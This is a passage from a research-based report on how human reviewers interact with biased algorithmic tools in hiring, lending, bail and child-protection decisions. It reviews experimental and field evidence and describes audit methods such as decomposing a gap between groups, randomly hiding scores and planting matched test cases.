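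Bankers and recruiters would have done better if they had always followed either tool. Without a tool, bankers recovered 109 points on a loan of 100, and recruiters hired people who solved 59 sums, which was no better than choosing at random. With a tool, they did about the same. If they had always followed the generic tool, they would have recovered 120 points and hired people who solved 65 sums. The fair tool was less accurate, and always following it would have given 115 points and 61 sums. The researchers did not test the tools on a separate set of applicants, so the tools' figures may overstate their accuracy.

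Their fuller report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), reports how biased participants were on their own. A woman had about a 54% chance of being chosen over an otherwise similar man. Participants were about 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose an applicant from the other country than one from their own.

The preference for women disappeared with the fair tool and, according to the conference paper, became a bias against women with the generic tool. According to the fuller report on the same experiment, which is more cautiously worded, the generic tool offset the overall preference for women, and the reversal appeared among male participants.

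The generic tool shifted choices against Italian applicants, while the fair tool left German participants' bias against Italians unchanged. The fair tool did not grade nationality, but the screen still showed it, so participants could still use it in their decisions.

A tool that people follow only slightly more often than chance can change the overall result. Suppose a tool prefers the man in each of 1,000 pairs of equally qualified men and women, and recruiters who would otherwise choose evenly pick him 55% of the time. They hire 550 men and 450 women, so women's selection rate is 0.82 times men's. That passes the four-fifths rule, although the recruiters hire 50 fewer women than they would have without the tool.

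The researchers then interviewed 13 of the participants and held small workshops with some of them. The interviewees distinguished their own biases from those of their employer and of society. They saw their role as representing the employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. Where fairness and the company's interests conflicted, they put the company first.

The volunteers also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a tool, and said they lacked feedback on whether their decisions had been right. They believed they were better than software at judging individual cases and qualities such as how someone comes across in an interview. The experiment gives little support for this belief, although they did not get to meet any applicants in it. Thirteen volunteers cannot show how common these attitudes are, but their answers suggest that a reviewer may accept a biased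 recommendation because it fits what she thinks her employer wants.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The Washington participants copied the tool almost exactly, while the European professionals hardly followed it. Experience may explain part of this, but so may other differences between the two experiments. The Washington candidates were equally good, so the recommendation was often the only reason to prefer one. The European participants saw differences in education, income and interview scores, and had already told the researchers which traits they valued. They also stood to earn more by choosing well, and had read an explanation of how the tool treated gender and nationality.

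Professional experience alone is unlikely to protect reviewers from a biased recommendation. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) describes earlier work by Adam and colleagues on mental health emergencies, in which biased recommendations strongly influenced both experts and non-experts. Wilson and colleagues also note that previous studies disagree about whether people amplify or reduce a tool's bias, so an employer cannot use either 90% or 55% to predict how its own staff will respond. The Washington result is most relevant when candidates are hard to tell apart and time is short, as is often the case when a recruiter is narrowing a long list to a shortlist.

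### Bias that remains after the tool is gone

If people learn from a biased tool, replacing it will not remove all of the bias. Vicente and Matute tested this with a simulated medical task. Participants diagnosed an invented disease from images of tissue, according to whether dark or light cells were more common. Some saw a recommendation above each image. In the first two experiments, it was right for 50 of the 60 images but always wrong for one type, in which 40% of the cells were dark and 60% were light. People working without recommendations seldom got that type wrong, so those who followed the bad advice could probably have avoided the mistake.

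In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those who had the tool misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten critical images, compared with 0.7 for those without it. The second experiment, with 199 people recruited online, added a phase in which nobody had the tool. People who had used the tool misclassified 35% of the critical images while they had it and 18% after it was removed. Those who had never used it misclassified 6% and 5% in the same two phases.

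The bias also spread to new cases. Five images in the unaided phase had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so they had no correct answer. Former users of the tool classified an average of 2.9 of them in the direction of its earlier mistake, compared with 2.2 for everyone else.

A third experiment, with 197 people, found that practising without the tool first did not help. People who began without it misclassified 7% of the critical images, then 37% once they had it. Those who began with the tool also misclassified 37%, then 33% once they no longer had it, which was not a significant improvement. About 81% of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the recommendations, so noticing that a tool makes mistakes is evidently not enough to stop people from repeating them.

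*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found the carry-over again in two experiments. People who had received no warning about the tool misclassified 19% to 31% of the critical images after it was removed. Warnings reduced the copying but did not eliminate it.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) found a similar effect with faces. Participants saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces looked, on average, more happy or more sad. Half of the sets were sadder, but an initial group of 50 people called 53% of all sets sad. The researchers trained an image-recognition model on those answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as sad. The model exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent, and leaning towards "sad" was an easy way to predict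 them.

New participants then worked with the model. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw the model's answer, and could then change theirs. Before working with the model, they had called 49.9% of the sets sad. In the initial answers they gave before seeing the model's answer for each set, they called 50.7% sad in the first block of trials with the model and 61.4% in the last.

Participants who instead saw other people's answers did not become more biased over time. The difference came partly from the model's stronger and more consistent bias, and partly from what participants believed about the model. When the researchers said the model's answers came from a human, participants still became more biased, but less so. The same kind of learning can also be useful, since Glickman and Sharot found that people's judgements improved when they worked with an accurate model.

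This suggests that a recruiter at the logistics company who has used a biased résumé tool for a year may continue to underrate the same candidates after the company replaces it. The experiments do not prove this. Vicente and Matute's participants classified coloured cells, not people, and worked without the tool in the same session. No one in these experiments had to make a decision weeks later or received feedback that might correct a bad habit.

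### Following the tool when it fits a stereotype

The evidence for selective adherence is more mixed. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested it in the Netherlands by varying whether the advice matched a stereotype about the person's group. In one experiment, participants followed the advice more readily when it matched, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The pattern did not appear in a later experiment with civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits affair, which was then recent, had made officials more alert to discrimination. That explanation is reasonable, but we cannot tell from an experiment run after the affair how the same officials would have behaved before it.

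The Washington figures show little selective adherence. For high-status jobs, people followed severely biased recommendations in about 90% of rounds when the bias favoured White candidates and 91% when it favoured non-White candidates. For low-status jobs, the figures were 85% and 86%. Participants' stated beliefs about race and status did not help predict their choices. These averages could hide individuals who lean in opposite directions, but they would have shown a strong general tendency to accept only stereotyped advice.

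The European results are harder to interpret. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people followed the generic tool more often when it shared their preferences, but they also found that participants' own preferences for men or women affected choices about equally with the generic tool and with no tool. If the conclusion were right, those preferences should have mattered more with the tool, because people who preferred men would have accepted its advice and people who preferred women would have rejected it.

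Their results by type of participant are inconclusive. The generic tool moved men further towards male applicants than it moved women, which fits selective adherence. On nationality, Gaudeul and colleagues write in one passage of the fuller report that the tool's bias against Italians had more effect on Italian participants, and in another that it had more effect on Germans. The experiment clearly shows that people bring their own preferences to a decision, but not that a tool strengthens them.

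An employer still has reason to check for selective adherence, because it appeared in one of the Dutch experiments. But the employer should not assume that reviewers will resist a tool whose bias contradicts the usual stereotypes.

### Why people copy a tool

One possible cause is anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards the first figure or suggestion they see. A recruiter who sees a low score before reading a résumé may judge it weak when she would otherwise have called it average. Anchoring may well have contributed to the Washington results, because the recommendations appeared alongside the résumés. It cannot explain the growing bias in Glickman and Sharot's participants, who gave their first answer before seeing the model's answer to the same case. Hiding the score until the recruiter has formed a view would therefore prevent anchoring on that candidate, but not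 the effect of the scores she saw for earlier candidates.

Copying also saves effort, since reading a label is easier than comparing cells or assessing a career. In Vicente and Matute's second and third experiments, people made more mistakes on the critical images as they went on using the tool, which is consistent with their checking less. In the second, their error rate fell by about half once the label was removed. In the 2026 study, participants who received no information about the tool's accuracy estimated that 22% of its recommendations were wrong, fairly close to the true figure of 17%. Yet they followed its wrong recommendations more than participants who were told that 20% of its recommendations were wrong. They may have known that some of the advice was bad but not made the effort to find out which. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly by varying the time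 available or the difficulty of checking while keeping the advice the same.

A biased tool may also change a person's idea of what a good candidate looks like. After months of low scores for people from shop management, the recruiter may come to see that background as a weakness. This would explain why bias continues after the tool is gone and spreads to new cases. Another explanation, from Vicente and Matute, is that people need time to return to careful work once the tool is off. But carelessness alone should produce mistakes in both directions on images with equal numbers of dark and light cells. Former users leaned towards the tool's earlier mistake, which suggests they had learned the bias from it.

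Finally, people may feel less responsible for a decision that they share with a machine. The European interviews suggest something similar, but those participants deferred to their employer rather than to the software. None of the experiments varied who would have to answer for the result, so they cannot show whether feeling less responsible makes people copy the machine's recommendations. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of recruiters the same biased recommendations and telling only one group that they would have to justify each rejection to the applicant.

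## What happens in real workplaces: recruiters, judges and caseworkers

Real reviewers work under conditions that experiments rarely reproduce. A recruiter or judge may see hundreds of recommendations from the same tool, have information that the tool lacks, and have to answer for a decision that goes wrong. Field studies can observe these conditions, but researchers can seldom randomise who sees a recommendation, so most of these studies compare cases that also differ in other ways.

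### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, also finds candidates for employers. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact about 23 people for each vacancy. In 2023 the company introduced a tool that recommends 100 candidates at the start of each search, and recruiters can check this list or skip it. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analyses 58,765 jobs that recruiters completed from April 2023 to July 2025. Kaya works for Jobindex and had access to its records of which candidates recruiters viewed, clicked on and contacted.

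The researchers calculated the ratio of women's selection rate to men's, counting everyone with an available CV as a possible candidate. Jobindex stopped asking about gender in September 2021, so the researchers inferred it from first names where necessary. They found the same trends when they included only people who had stated their gender.

| Candidates | Jobs | Ratio of women to men |
|---|---|---|
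| The tool's top candidates | 58,765 | 0.699 |
| People contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 21,695 | 0.813 |
| People contacted by recruiters who checked the list | 37,070 | 0.854 |
| – chosen from the list | 37,070 | 0.791 |
| – found by searching afterwards | 37,070 | 0.876 |

The top row shows what would have happened if Jobindex had automatically contacted as many candidates as the recruiters did, starting with those the tool ranked highest. Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination of recruiters and tool was "more than the sum of its parts" and produced the fairest lists.

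The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The difference between recruiters who checked the list and those who skipped it is 0.041, although the paper's text gives 0.063, which is the difference between 0.876 and 0.813. Recruiters also chose when to check the list, often based on a job's difficulty and industry, so the jobs for which they checked it differed from the jobs for which they skipped it.

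The tool's own recommendations show how much this could matter. The ratio for its top candidates was 0.710 in jobs where recruiters checked the list and 0.699 across all jobs. If the overall figure is roughly a weighted average, the ratio was about 0.68 in jobs where recruiters skipped the list. Checking the list could not have changed the tool's ranking, so the difference of about 0.03 between the checked and skipped jobs probably reflects the jobs themselves. That difference is equal to most of the 0.041 gap between the two groups of recruiters.

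A comparison within the same jobs is more convincing. In jobs where recruiters checked the tool's list, automatically contacting its top candidates would have given a ratio of 0.710. The people recruiters chose from the list had a ratio of 0.791, and the recruiters' full selection, including people they found themselves, had one of 0.854. The recruiters therefore reduced the tool's bias but did not remove it.

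They did so without seeing candidates' names, photos, dates of birth or gender, which Jobindex hides. They could see work experience, education, skills and sometimes location. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have wanted a more diverse shortlist, consciously or not, but it is hard to balance a list by gender without knowing anyone's gender. The tool may also have learned an older bias from the years when recruiters could still see names and photos, in which case hiding those details from recruiters did not remove the bias from the tool.

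The ratio was higher among candidates who got more of a recruiter's attention. When recruiters skipped the list, it was 0.687 for candidates they saw in search results, 0.693 for those they clicked on and 0.813 for those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers take this as a sign that more careful consideration leads to fairer choices. But they did not measure time per candidate, and the women in the search results may have been better matches on average than the men.

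None of these ratios takes qualifications into account. A company looking for an electrician will find mostly men, because men account for 81% of the CVs in that category. Kaya and Bogers therefore compared the people contacted with the CVs in the same job category. Recruiters still favoured men in about 85% of the 87 categories. The ratio was 0.59 for electricians and 0.73 for childcare, where women account for 64% of the CVs, but 1.39 for executive managers and board members. Qualifications could still differ within a category.

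Jobindex has data on how candidates responded, but not on whom employers eventually hired. Of the candidates contacted, 15% replied positively. Jobs with a higher ratio of women had a very slightly higher share of positive replies, so there was no sign that contacting more women produced worse matches from the candidates' point of view.

### Judges deciding bail

A bail judge decides whether a person waiting for trial can go home, and on what conditions. Many US courts give judges a score that predicts whether the person will miss a court date or be arrested again. Judges have little time to weigh the score because bail hearings last two to five minutes, according to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of large urban courts.

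Kentucky judges had access to defendants' risk levels (low, moderate or high) before they received any advice on how to use them. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, which gave researchers a comparison group. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used more than 130,000 bail decisions to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the prediction.

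Before the law, judges released 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Afterwards, that rate rose by about 15 percentage points more than the rate for high-risk defendants. Some of this increase may have come from another part of the law, which required judges to consider the risk level they could previously ignore. Albright adjusted for this in cases near the cut-off between moderate and high risk, and estimated that the recommendation alone made release without money bail 30% to 40% more common. Judges could override the recommendation with a reason as short as "flight risk".

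Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a person they released committed a crime, they could say they had followed the legislature's advice. Some defendants faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, so the label "low risk" gave the judge no new information. Even for them, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%, so the recommendation must have done more than inform judges about risk. Judges may have wanted protection from blame, but they may also have deferred to the legislature's view of how bail should work.

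The recommendation helped white defendants more than Black defendants. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) estimated that it increased release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Black defendants were 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to be released without money bail. If every judge had followed the recommendation exactly, the gap would still have been 3.3 points, because Black defendants had higher risk scores on average.

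Most of the difference arose because the judges who responded most saw fewer Black defendants. Suppose one judge handles 900 white and 50 Black defendants, and another handles 100 white and 150 Black defendants. Both release 30% of each group without money bail. After a new recommendation, the first judge raises the rate to 50% for both groups, while the second changes nothing. The overall rate rises to 48% for white defendants but only 35% for Black defendants, even though each judge treats the two groups alike.

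Judges with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. When Albright allowed each judge to respond differently, the racial difference in the recommendation's effect shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. This pattern is different from selective adherence, and an audit of one judge at a time would miss it. It is unclear why these judges responded less. They may have expected the recommendation to give them less political protection, but the relationship lost its statistical significance once Albright accounted for whether a county was rural. The 2025 version of the paper leaves out the analysis by race, so these figures are less settled than the main result.

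### When judges override the tool

The Kentucky study shows that recommendations change decisions, but it does not show whether judges were right to reject them. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) examines that question for bail. Nobody can observe what a person in jail would have done if released, so the researchers developed statistical methods to estimate it.

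They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges may have done better because they were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm did not have and less likely to overreact to striking events, but the evidence for this is only suggestive. An organisation that looked only at the average override would conclude that human discretion was useless and might take it away from the few people who used it well.

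An override can also look like a mistake because the reviewer has an aim other than accurate prediction. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied Virginia's adoption of risk scores in criminal sentencing. Judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores, but the researchers detected no improvement in public safety or fall in incarceration. Judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, notably by being lenient with young people. Young people have a higher risk of reoffending, but many judges consider them less to blame.

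Using simulations, Stevenson and Doleac estimated that if judges had followed every recommendation, fewer people would have gone to prison, but young people would have received longer sentences. In an earlier version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) estimated that full compliance might have slightly increased racial disparities. However, the abstract of a lecture by Stevenson, published by Harvard's data science initiative (HDSI, 2021), reports racial disparities both in the scores and in how judges applied them, so judges were not necessarily correcting a racial bias.

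Imai and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which one judge saw a pretrial risk score in some of about 1,900 cases. On average, the score had little effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. It also had little effect on racial differences, but it appeared to widen the gap between the judge's treatment of men and women, to men's disadvantage.

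Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) later reanalysed the trial and found that the score did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions. Decisions based on the score alone would generally have been worse than the judge's. Another study found that most judges do worse than an algorithm when they override it. The results may differ because that study examined a different tool, or because the Wisconsin judge was unusually good. A trial with one judge cannot show how others would have used the score.

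Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, point out that the trial's analysis treats each case separately, although the same judge made decisions with and without the score. If the judge learned something from the score and applied it to cases without one, the trial would underestimate the score's effect. Imai and colleagues found no sign of this, but acknowledged that their test might have been too weak to detect it.

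### Caseworkers deciding which children to visit

Child-protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which reports to investigate. Since 2016 they have had a score that uses public records to predict how likely a child is to enter foster care. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng and colleagues (2022) analysed four years of these decisions and interviewed workers. If investigations had been based on the score alone, the investigation rate for Black children would have been 20 percentage points higher than for white children. The workers' decisions reduced that gap to 9 points.

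The workers said they considered the whole situation and allowed for the score's limitations. For example, a caller may describe an injury that does not appear in any public record. The 20-point gap, however, comes from a simulation, because the county never let the score decide by itself. A smaller gap is also not necessarily better. Workers could narrow it by avoiding needless investigations of Black families, which would be an improvement, or by missing Black children who were in danger. The study's findings on accuracy were less clear than those on the racial gap.

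A technical fault in the same county provides better evidence that workers can recognise bad advice. The fault caused the system to display some incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had other information about the family, so they did not have to rely on the score alone.

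Grimon and Mills ran a field experiment in which child-protection workers in another US county saw a risk score for some reports, chosen at random, and not for others. Access to the score reduced children's hospital visits for injuries by about 30% and narrowed disparities between groups. Because of the random assignment, this is stronger evidence of the score's effect than the Allegheny comparison. The workers' notes suggest that the score freed them to concentrate on details of the allegation that it did not cover.

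### Why the results differ

Reviewers made a tool's results more equal at Jobindex and in Allegheny County, but judges' uneven responses widened a racial gap in Kentucky. In the Washington experiment, reviewers mostly followed the tool. Several differences between these settings could explain why the findings vary, but researchers have tested only some of them.

The best-supported explanation is that some reviewers had extra information. A reviewer can correct a tool's mistake only if she has some reason to think it is wrong. The Washington participants had almost none, because the candidates were equally qualified, whereas the Allegheny workers had heard the call. The faulty scores in Allegheny come close to a direct test of this explanation. But extra information helps only if it is relevant and the reviewer knows how to use it. The European professionals saw details about each applicant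 and still chose no better than chance, and most bail judges do not improve on the algorithm when they override it.

Hiding candidates' identities may have helped at Jobindex, but the study cannot show this because no recruiters in it could see names or photos. The company had removed them in 2021, before it introduced the tool. To find out whether this helped, the company would have to compare recruiters who saw names with others who did not, and check that CVs did not reveal gender in other ways.

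Recruiters at Jobindex could look beyond the tool's list, and the people they found that way included a higher proportion of women than those they chose from the list. Participants in the Washington experiment could consider only the five people on the screen. It is unclear whether checking the list improved the search that followed, as Kaya and Bogers suggest. They could not establish how it would do so, and recruiters' decisions to check the list were not random.

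Researchers have not properly tested how the time spent on each decision affects outcomes in these workplaces. Kentucky judges made their decisions in a few minutes and responded strongly to the recommendation. At Jobindex, the ratio varied considerably from month to month. Recruiters there spend less time on each job in busy periods, which Kaya and Bogers consider a plausible explanation, but the mix of vacancies may also change with the season.

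Public accountability can make judges follow an algorithm more often without noticeably improving their decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) compared bail decisions before and after competitive elections for judges. Just before an election, judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and there was little change in how many defendants missed court or were arrested again.

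This may be because the public sees only one kind of mistake. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that people notice when a released defendant fails to appear, but they cannot know whether a jailed defendant would have appeared. Lenders and employers face the same imbalance. Holding a recruiter responsible only for visible mistakes, such as hiring a bad supervisor against the tool's advice, could therefore make her more likely to reject candidates with low scores.

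The effect of review also depends on how the reviewer's own bias compares with the tool's. Suppose the final result usually falls halfway between the tool's recommendation and what the reviewer would have done alone. If the tool's selection-rate ratio is 0.70 and the reviewer's is 0.90, review raises the ratio to 0.80. If the figures are reversed, review lowers it from 0.90 to 0.80. This would help to explain why recruiters improved on the tool at Jobindex, where even those who skipped the list had a ratio of 0.813.

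Kaya and Bogers describe an experiment in which Peng and colleagues (2019) gave people gender-balanced lists of candidates. The balanced lists reduced gender bias in the final choices for some occupations, but not for others, where people had strong preferences.

Reviewers also differ from one another more in some workplaces than in others. At Jobindex, differences between recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in the ratio from job to job, perhaps because they all use the same search system. Judges have more independence, and Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that judges in Kentucky and Virginia varied widely in how far they followed their tools. A new search system might therefore change results at Jobindex more than retraining a few recruiters would, while a court would need to look at its judges individually.

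The effect of using a tool for years remains uncertain. In the experiments with coloured cells, people copied the tool's mistakes more as they went on, but judges in Virginia appeared to use the scores less over time, according to the 2019 version of Stevenson and Doleac. At Jobindex, in jobs where recruiters checked the list, the ratio of women rose over the 27 months, possibly because the recruiters learned the tool's weaknesses. Most research cannot show which pattern is more common. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, and only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with repeated use.

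## Measuring how much bias comes from the tool and how much from the reviewers

The published studies disagree, so an organisation has to measure how its own reviewers behave. With good records, it can use simple arithmetic to work out how much the tool and the reviewers each contribute to a gap between groups, but it needs an experiment to find out how the tool changes reviewers' decisions.

### What to log

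For every case, the log should contain:

- the tool's score and recommendation, the version of the tool and the cut-off in force
- what the reviewer saw, including any summary, and whether she opened the original documents
- the final decision and who made it
- the time she spent on the case
- her reason for any override
- the later outcome where anyone knows it, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan.

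In its *Human review* guidance, the ICO expects organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them. Organisations also need to log acceptances to calculate an override rate. The time spent on each review helps to interpret that rate. A recruiter who accepts 95% of recommendations after four minutes on each file may agree with them, but one who takes ten seconds cannot have checked.

California employers must already keep part of this record. Rules that took effect on 1 October 2025 require them to keep automated-decision data for at least four years, according to the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). The law firm Proskauer notes that this includes data about individual applicants and employment decisions or outcomes.

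### Splitting a gap between the tool and the reviewers

A person can get a favourable decision in two ways. Either the tool recommends her and the reviewer accepts the recommendation, or the tool rejects her and the reviewer rescues her. For any group g, therefore:

final rate = r(g) × a(g) + (1 − r(g)) × s(g)

Here r is the share of the group that the tool recommends, a is the share of recommended applicants that the reviewer accepts, and s is the share of applicants rejected by the tool that the reviewer accepts anyway. This invented example has 200 applicants in each group.

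| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends | 80 of 200 (r = 0.40) | 60 of 200 (r = 0.30) |
| Reviewers accept | 76 of 80 (a = 0.95) | 51 of 60 (a = 0.85) |
| Reviewers rescue | 12 of 120 (s = 0.10) | 7 of 140 (s = 0.05) |
| Final favourable decisions | 88 (0.44) | 58 (0.29) |

The selection-rate ratio is 0.75 for the tool's recommendations and 0.66 after review, so review made the result less equal. The final gap is 15 percentage points.

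To split the gap, an analyst can calculate group B's final rate as if reviewers had treated it as they treated group A, which gives 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.355. The remaining gap of 8.5 points comes from the tool, and the other 6.5 points come from the reviewers. But the analyst could just as well apply group B's reviewer rates to group A. Group A's final rate would then have been 0.40 × 0.85 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.37, which attributes 8 points to the tool and 7 to the reviewers.

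The answers differ because a recommendation affects reviewers' decisions more in group A than in group B. In group A, a recommendation raises the chance of a favourable decision from 10% to 95%, a gain of 85 percentage points. In group B, it raises the chance from 5% to 85%, a gain of 80 points. The tool recommends ten more people per hundred in group A than in group B, and those ten recommendations add 8.5 favourable decisions at group A's rates but only 8 at group B's.

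The difference is small here, but it can be large. If reviewers ignored the tool for group B and approved half of that group regardless, a recommendation would not change a group B member's chance of approval. The tool would then contribute nothing to the gap at group B's rates, but still 8.5 points at group A's rates. Flachaire and Picard (2025), in *Decomposing Inequalities using Machine Learning and Overcoming Common Support Issues*, also stress how much the result depends on the choice of reference. An analyst should report both results so that nobody can pick the one that suits them.

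In 1955, the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for splitting the gap between two rates into parts, and demographers have long used it to compare death rates. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, explain that the method averages the two groups' rates instead of choosing one group as the reference. In the example, this attributes 8.25 points to the tool and 6.75 to the reviewers. Kitagawa also had a version that reports the overlap separately, giving 8 points for the tool, 6.5 for the reviewers and 0.5 for the overlap.

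The method needs only the rates for each group, so an outside auditor could check the logistics company's calculation without seeing anyone's résumé. Economists later extended the approach to traits such as years of experience. They call the part of a gap that comes from differences in those traits "explained" and the rest "unexplained". The unexplained part is not a direct measure of discrimination because, as *Decomposing mental health inequities* points out, it also includes the effect of anything the researchers did not observe. The explained part can contain discrimination too, for instance if one of the traits is an unbroken work history.

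### Why unequal override rates do not prove bias

In the example, reviewers rejected 5% of the tool's recommendations in group A and 15% in group B. The difference could come from bias against group B or from accurate reviewing. Reviewers who made no mistakes would reject the same shares if 5% of the people the tool recommended in group A, and 15% in group B, were unsuitable.

Equal override rates can also hide bias. If the reviewer turned down 10% of recommendations in both groups, she would be rejecting some suitable people from group A and letting some unsuitable people from group B through. An employer therefore needs to know how she treats equally suitable people from both groups. *Discrimination Against Immigrants in the Criminal Justice System* (2022) applies this standard to bail. It compares release rates for immigrant and native defendants with the same potential for pretrial misconduct,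 whatever the judge's reasons for treating them differently.

Bias at an earlier stage can make a later stage look fair. *A Causal Framework to Evaluate Racial Bias in Law Enforcement Systems* (2024) describes research that examined only police use of lethal force and concluded that there was no racial bias against minorities. Later researchers argued that such an analysis needs correcting. If police stop Black people on weaker grounds than other people, the Black people they stop will be less dangerous on average, so using force equally often against both groups would still be unfair. Similarly, if résumé software passes only the very best women, a recruiter who accepts men and women at the same rate holds the women to a higher standard.

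The split also does not show what would happen if the organisation replaced the tool. Reviewers made decisions with the recommendation on the screen, and some may have learned a bias from it, as participants did in the experiments with coloured cells. The formula attributes any bias learned this way to the reviewers rather than the tool.

### Outcomes that nobody can see

Reviewers are hard to judge by how their decisions turned out, because those decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. A bank can see which of its borrowers repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have done so. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It makes wrongful refusals, often the main harm in a discrimination case, the hardest mistakes to count.

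One answer is for the organisation to approve, at random, a few of the people it would have refused. A lender can do this with small loans, and an employer can invite a few low-scoring candidates to interview. This is hardly an option for courts, which would have to release defendants at random.

Statistical modelling is another approach. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (2023) treats both the risk assessment and the judge's decision as imperfect signs of whether a defendant would have broken the terms of release. It uses data from Prince William County, Virginia, to estimate whether the errors differ by race. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, which are hard to check because outcomes are missing.

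### Hiding the recommendation at random

A randomised experiment avoids much of this difficulty. The tool scores every case, but the reviewer sees the score only in a randomly chosen subset. A person still makes every decision, so an organisation can run the experiment even where the law does not allow a machine to decide alone.

The log must include the recommendations that reviewers did not see. In the Wisconsin bail trial, the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of the cases in which it was available and 69.9% of the cases in which it was hidden. Providing the recommendation therefore increased agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, so the 75.5% figure alone could overstate how much the judge relied on it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports these figures and sets out a method for comparing a person alone,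 a tool alone and the two together.

Comparing selection rates is simple and requires no data on later outcomes. The hidden-score cases give the ratio for reviewers alone, the other cases give the ratio for the team, and the log of recommendations gives the ratio for the tool. In the earlier example, the tool's ratio was 0.75 and the team's was 0.66, and the ordinary log would look the same whether the ratio for reviewers alone was 0.80 or 0.55. If it was 0.80, introducing the tool has made decisions less equal. If it was 0.55, the tool has made them more equal, although the reviewers are still undoing some of the benefit.

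The experiment can also show whether the tool reduces mistakes, even though the bank does not know how many of the people it refused would have repaid. Suppose a bank randomly splits 20,000 loan applications into two halves, reviews one with the score hidden and the other with it shown, and approves 7,000 in each. With the score hidden, 6,300 borrowers repay and 700 default. With the score shown, 6,500 repay and 500 default. Because the split was random, both halves should contain about the same number of people who would repay. Showing the score led staff to approve about 200 more of them, so it must have prevented about 200 wrongful refusals, as well as about 200 bad loans. The bank can repeat the calculation for men and women separately to see who benefited.

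This method works only if the score affects repayment through the decision alone. If staff told applicants their scores, some might behave differently. The method also measures the change in wrongful refusals, not the total number.

The tool alone is harder to judge, because it would have approved some people whom staff refused. If there are 1,000 of these people, anywhere from none to all of them might have repaid. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate the best and worst cases consistent with the data. The range between them may be narrow enough to show whether the tool would do better than the staff, but sometimes it will be too wide.

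Laboratory studies can compare the three arrangements using invented or historical cases. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), participants made parole decisions unaided, with an AI tool, and with a tool that also showed visual explanations of its bias. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour one arrangement, but people who start with the tool may still apply what they learned from it when they later decide unaided. Testing separate groups avoids this but requires more participants.

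### Comparing reviewers who get similar cases

If a manager gives difficult files to the most experienced recruiter, that recruiter's override rate will differ from her colleagues' for reasons unrelated to bias. Assigning files at random solves this, because over time every recruiter gets a similar mix. The company can then compare the recruiters' acceptance and rescue rates for each group.

Random assignment also reveals some of the missing outcomes. Suppose a strict loan officer approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, of whom 570 repay, and a lenient colleague approves 800 of a similar 1,000, of whom 730 repay. The lenient officer's 200 extra approvals produced 160 extra repayments, so about 80% of the applicants whom only the lenient officer would approve would repay. If that figure is 90% for women and 70% for men, the women in this group are safer borrowers than the men, which suggests that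 the strict officer holds women to a higher standard.

This reasoning assumes that the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one would. If they look for different things in an applicant, the calculation can be wrong. Ben-Michael and colleagues prefer to randomise the recommendation itself, because the experiment's design then guarantees most of the assumptions they need.

### Planting matched test cases

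An organisation can test reviewers directly by adding fictitious cases to their work. For each one, it writes versions that differ only in the trait of interest and in the tool's score. The logistics company could test for selective adherence with four versions of a résumé, showing each recruiter only one of them. The results might look like this:

| Share of recruiters who invite the candidate | Score of 75 | Score of 35 |
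|---|---|---|
| Candidate aged 30 | 80% | 40% |
| Candidate aged 58 | 78% | 15% |

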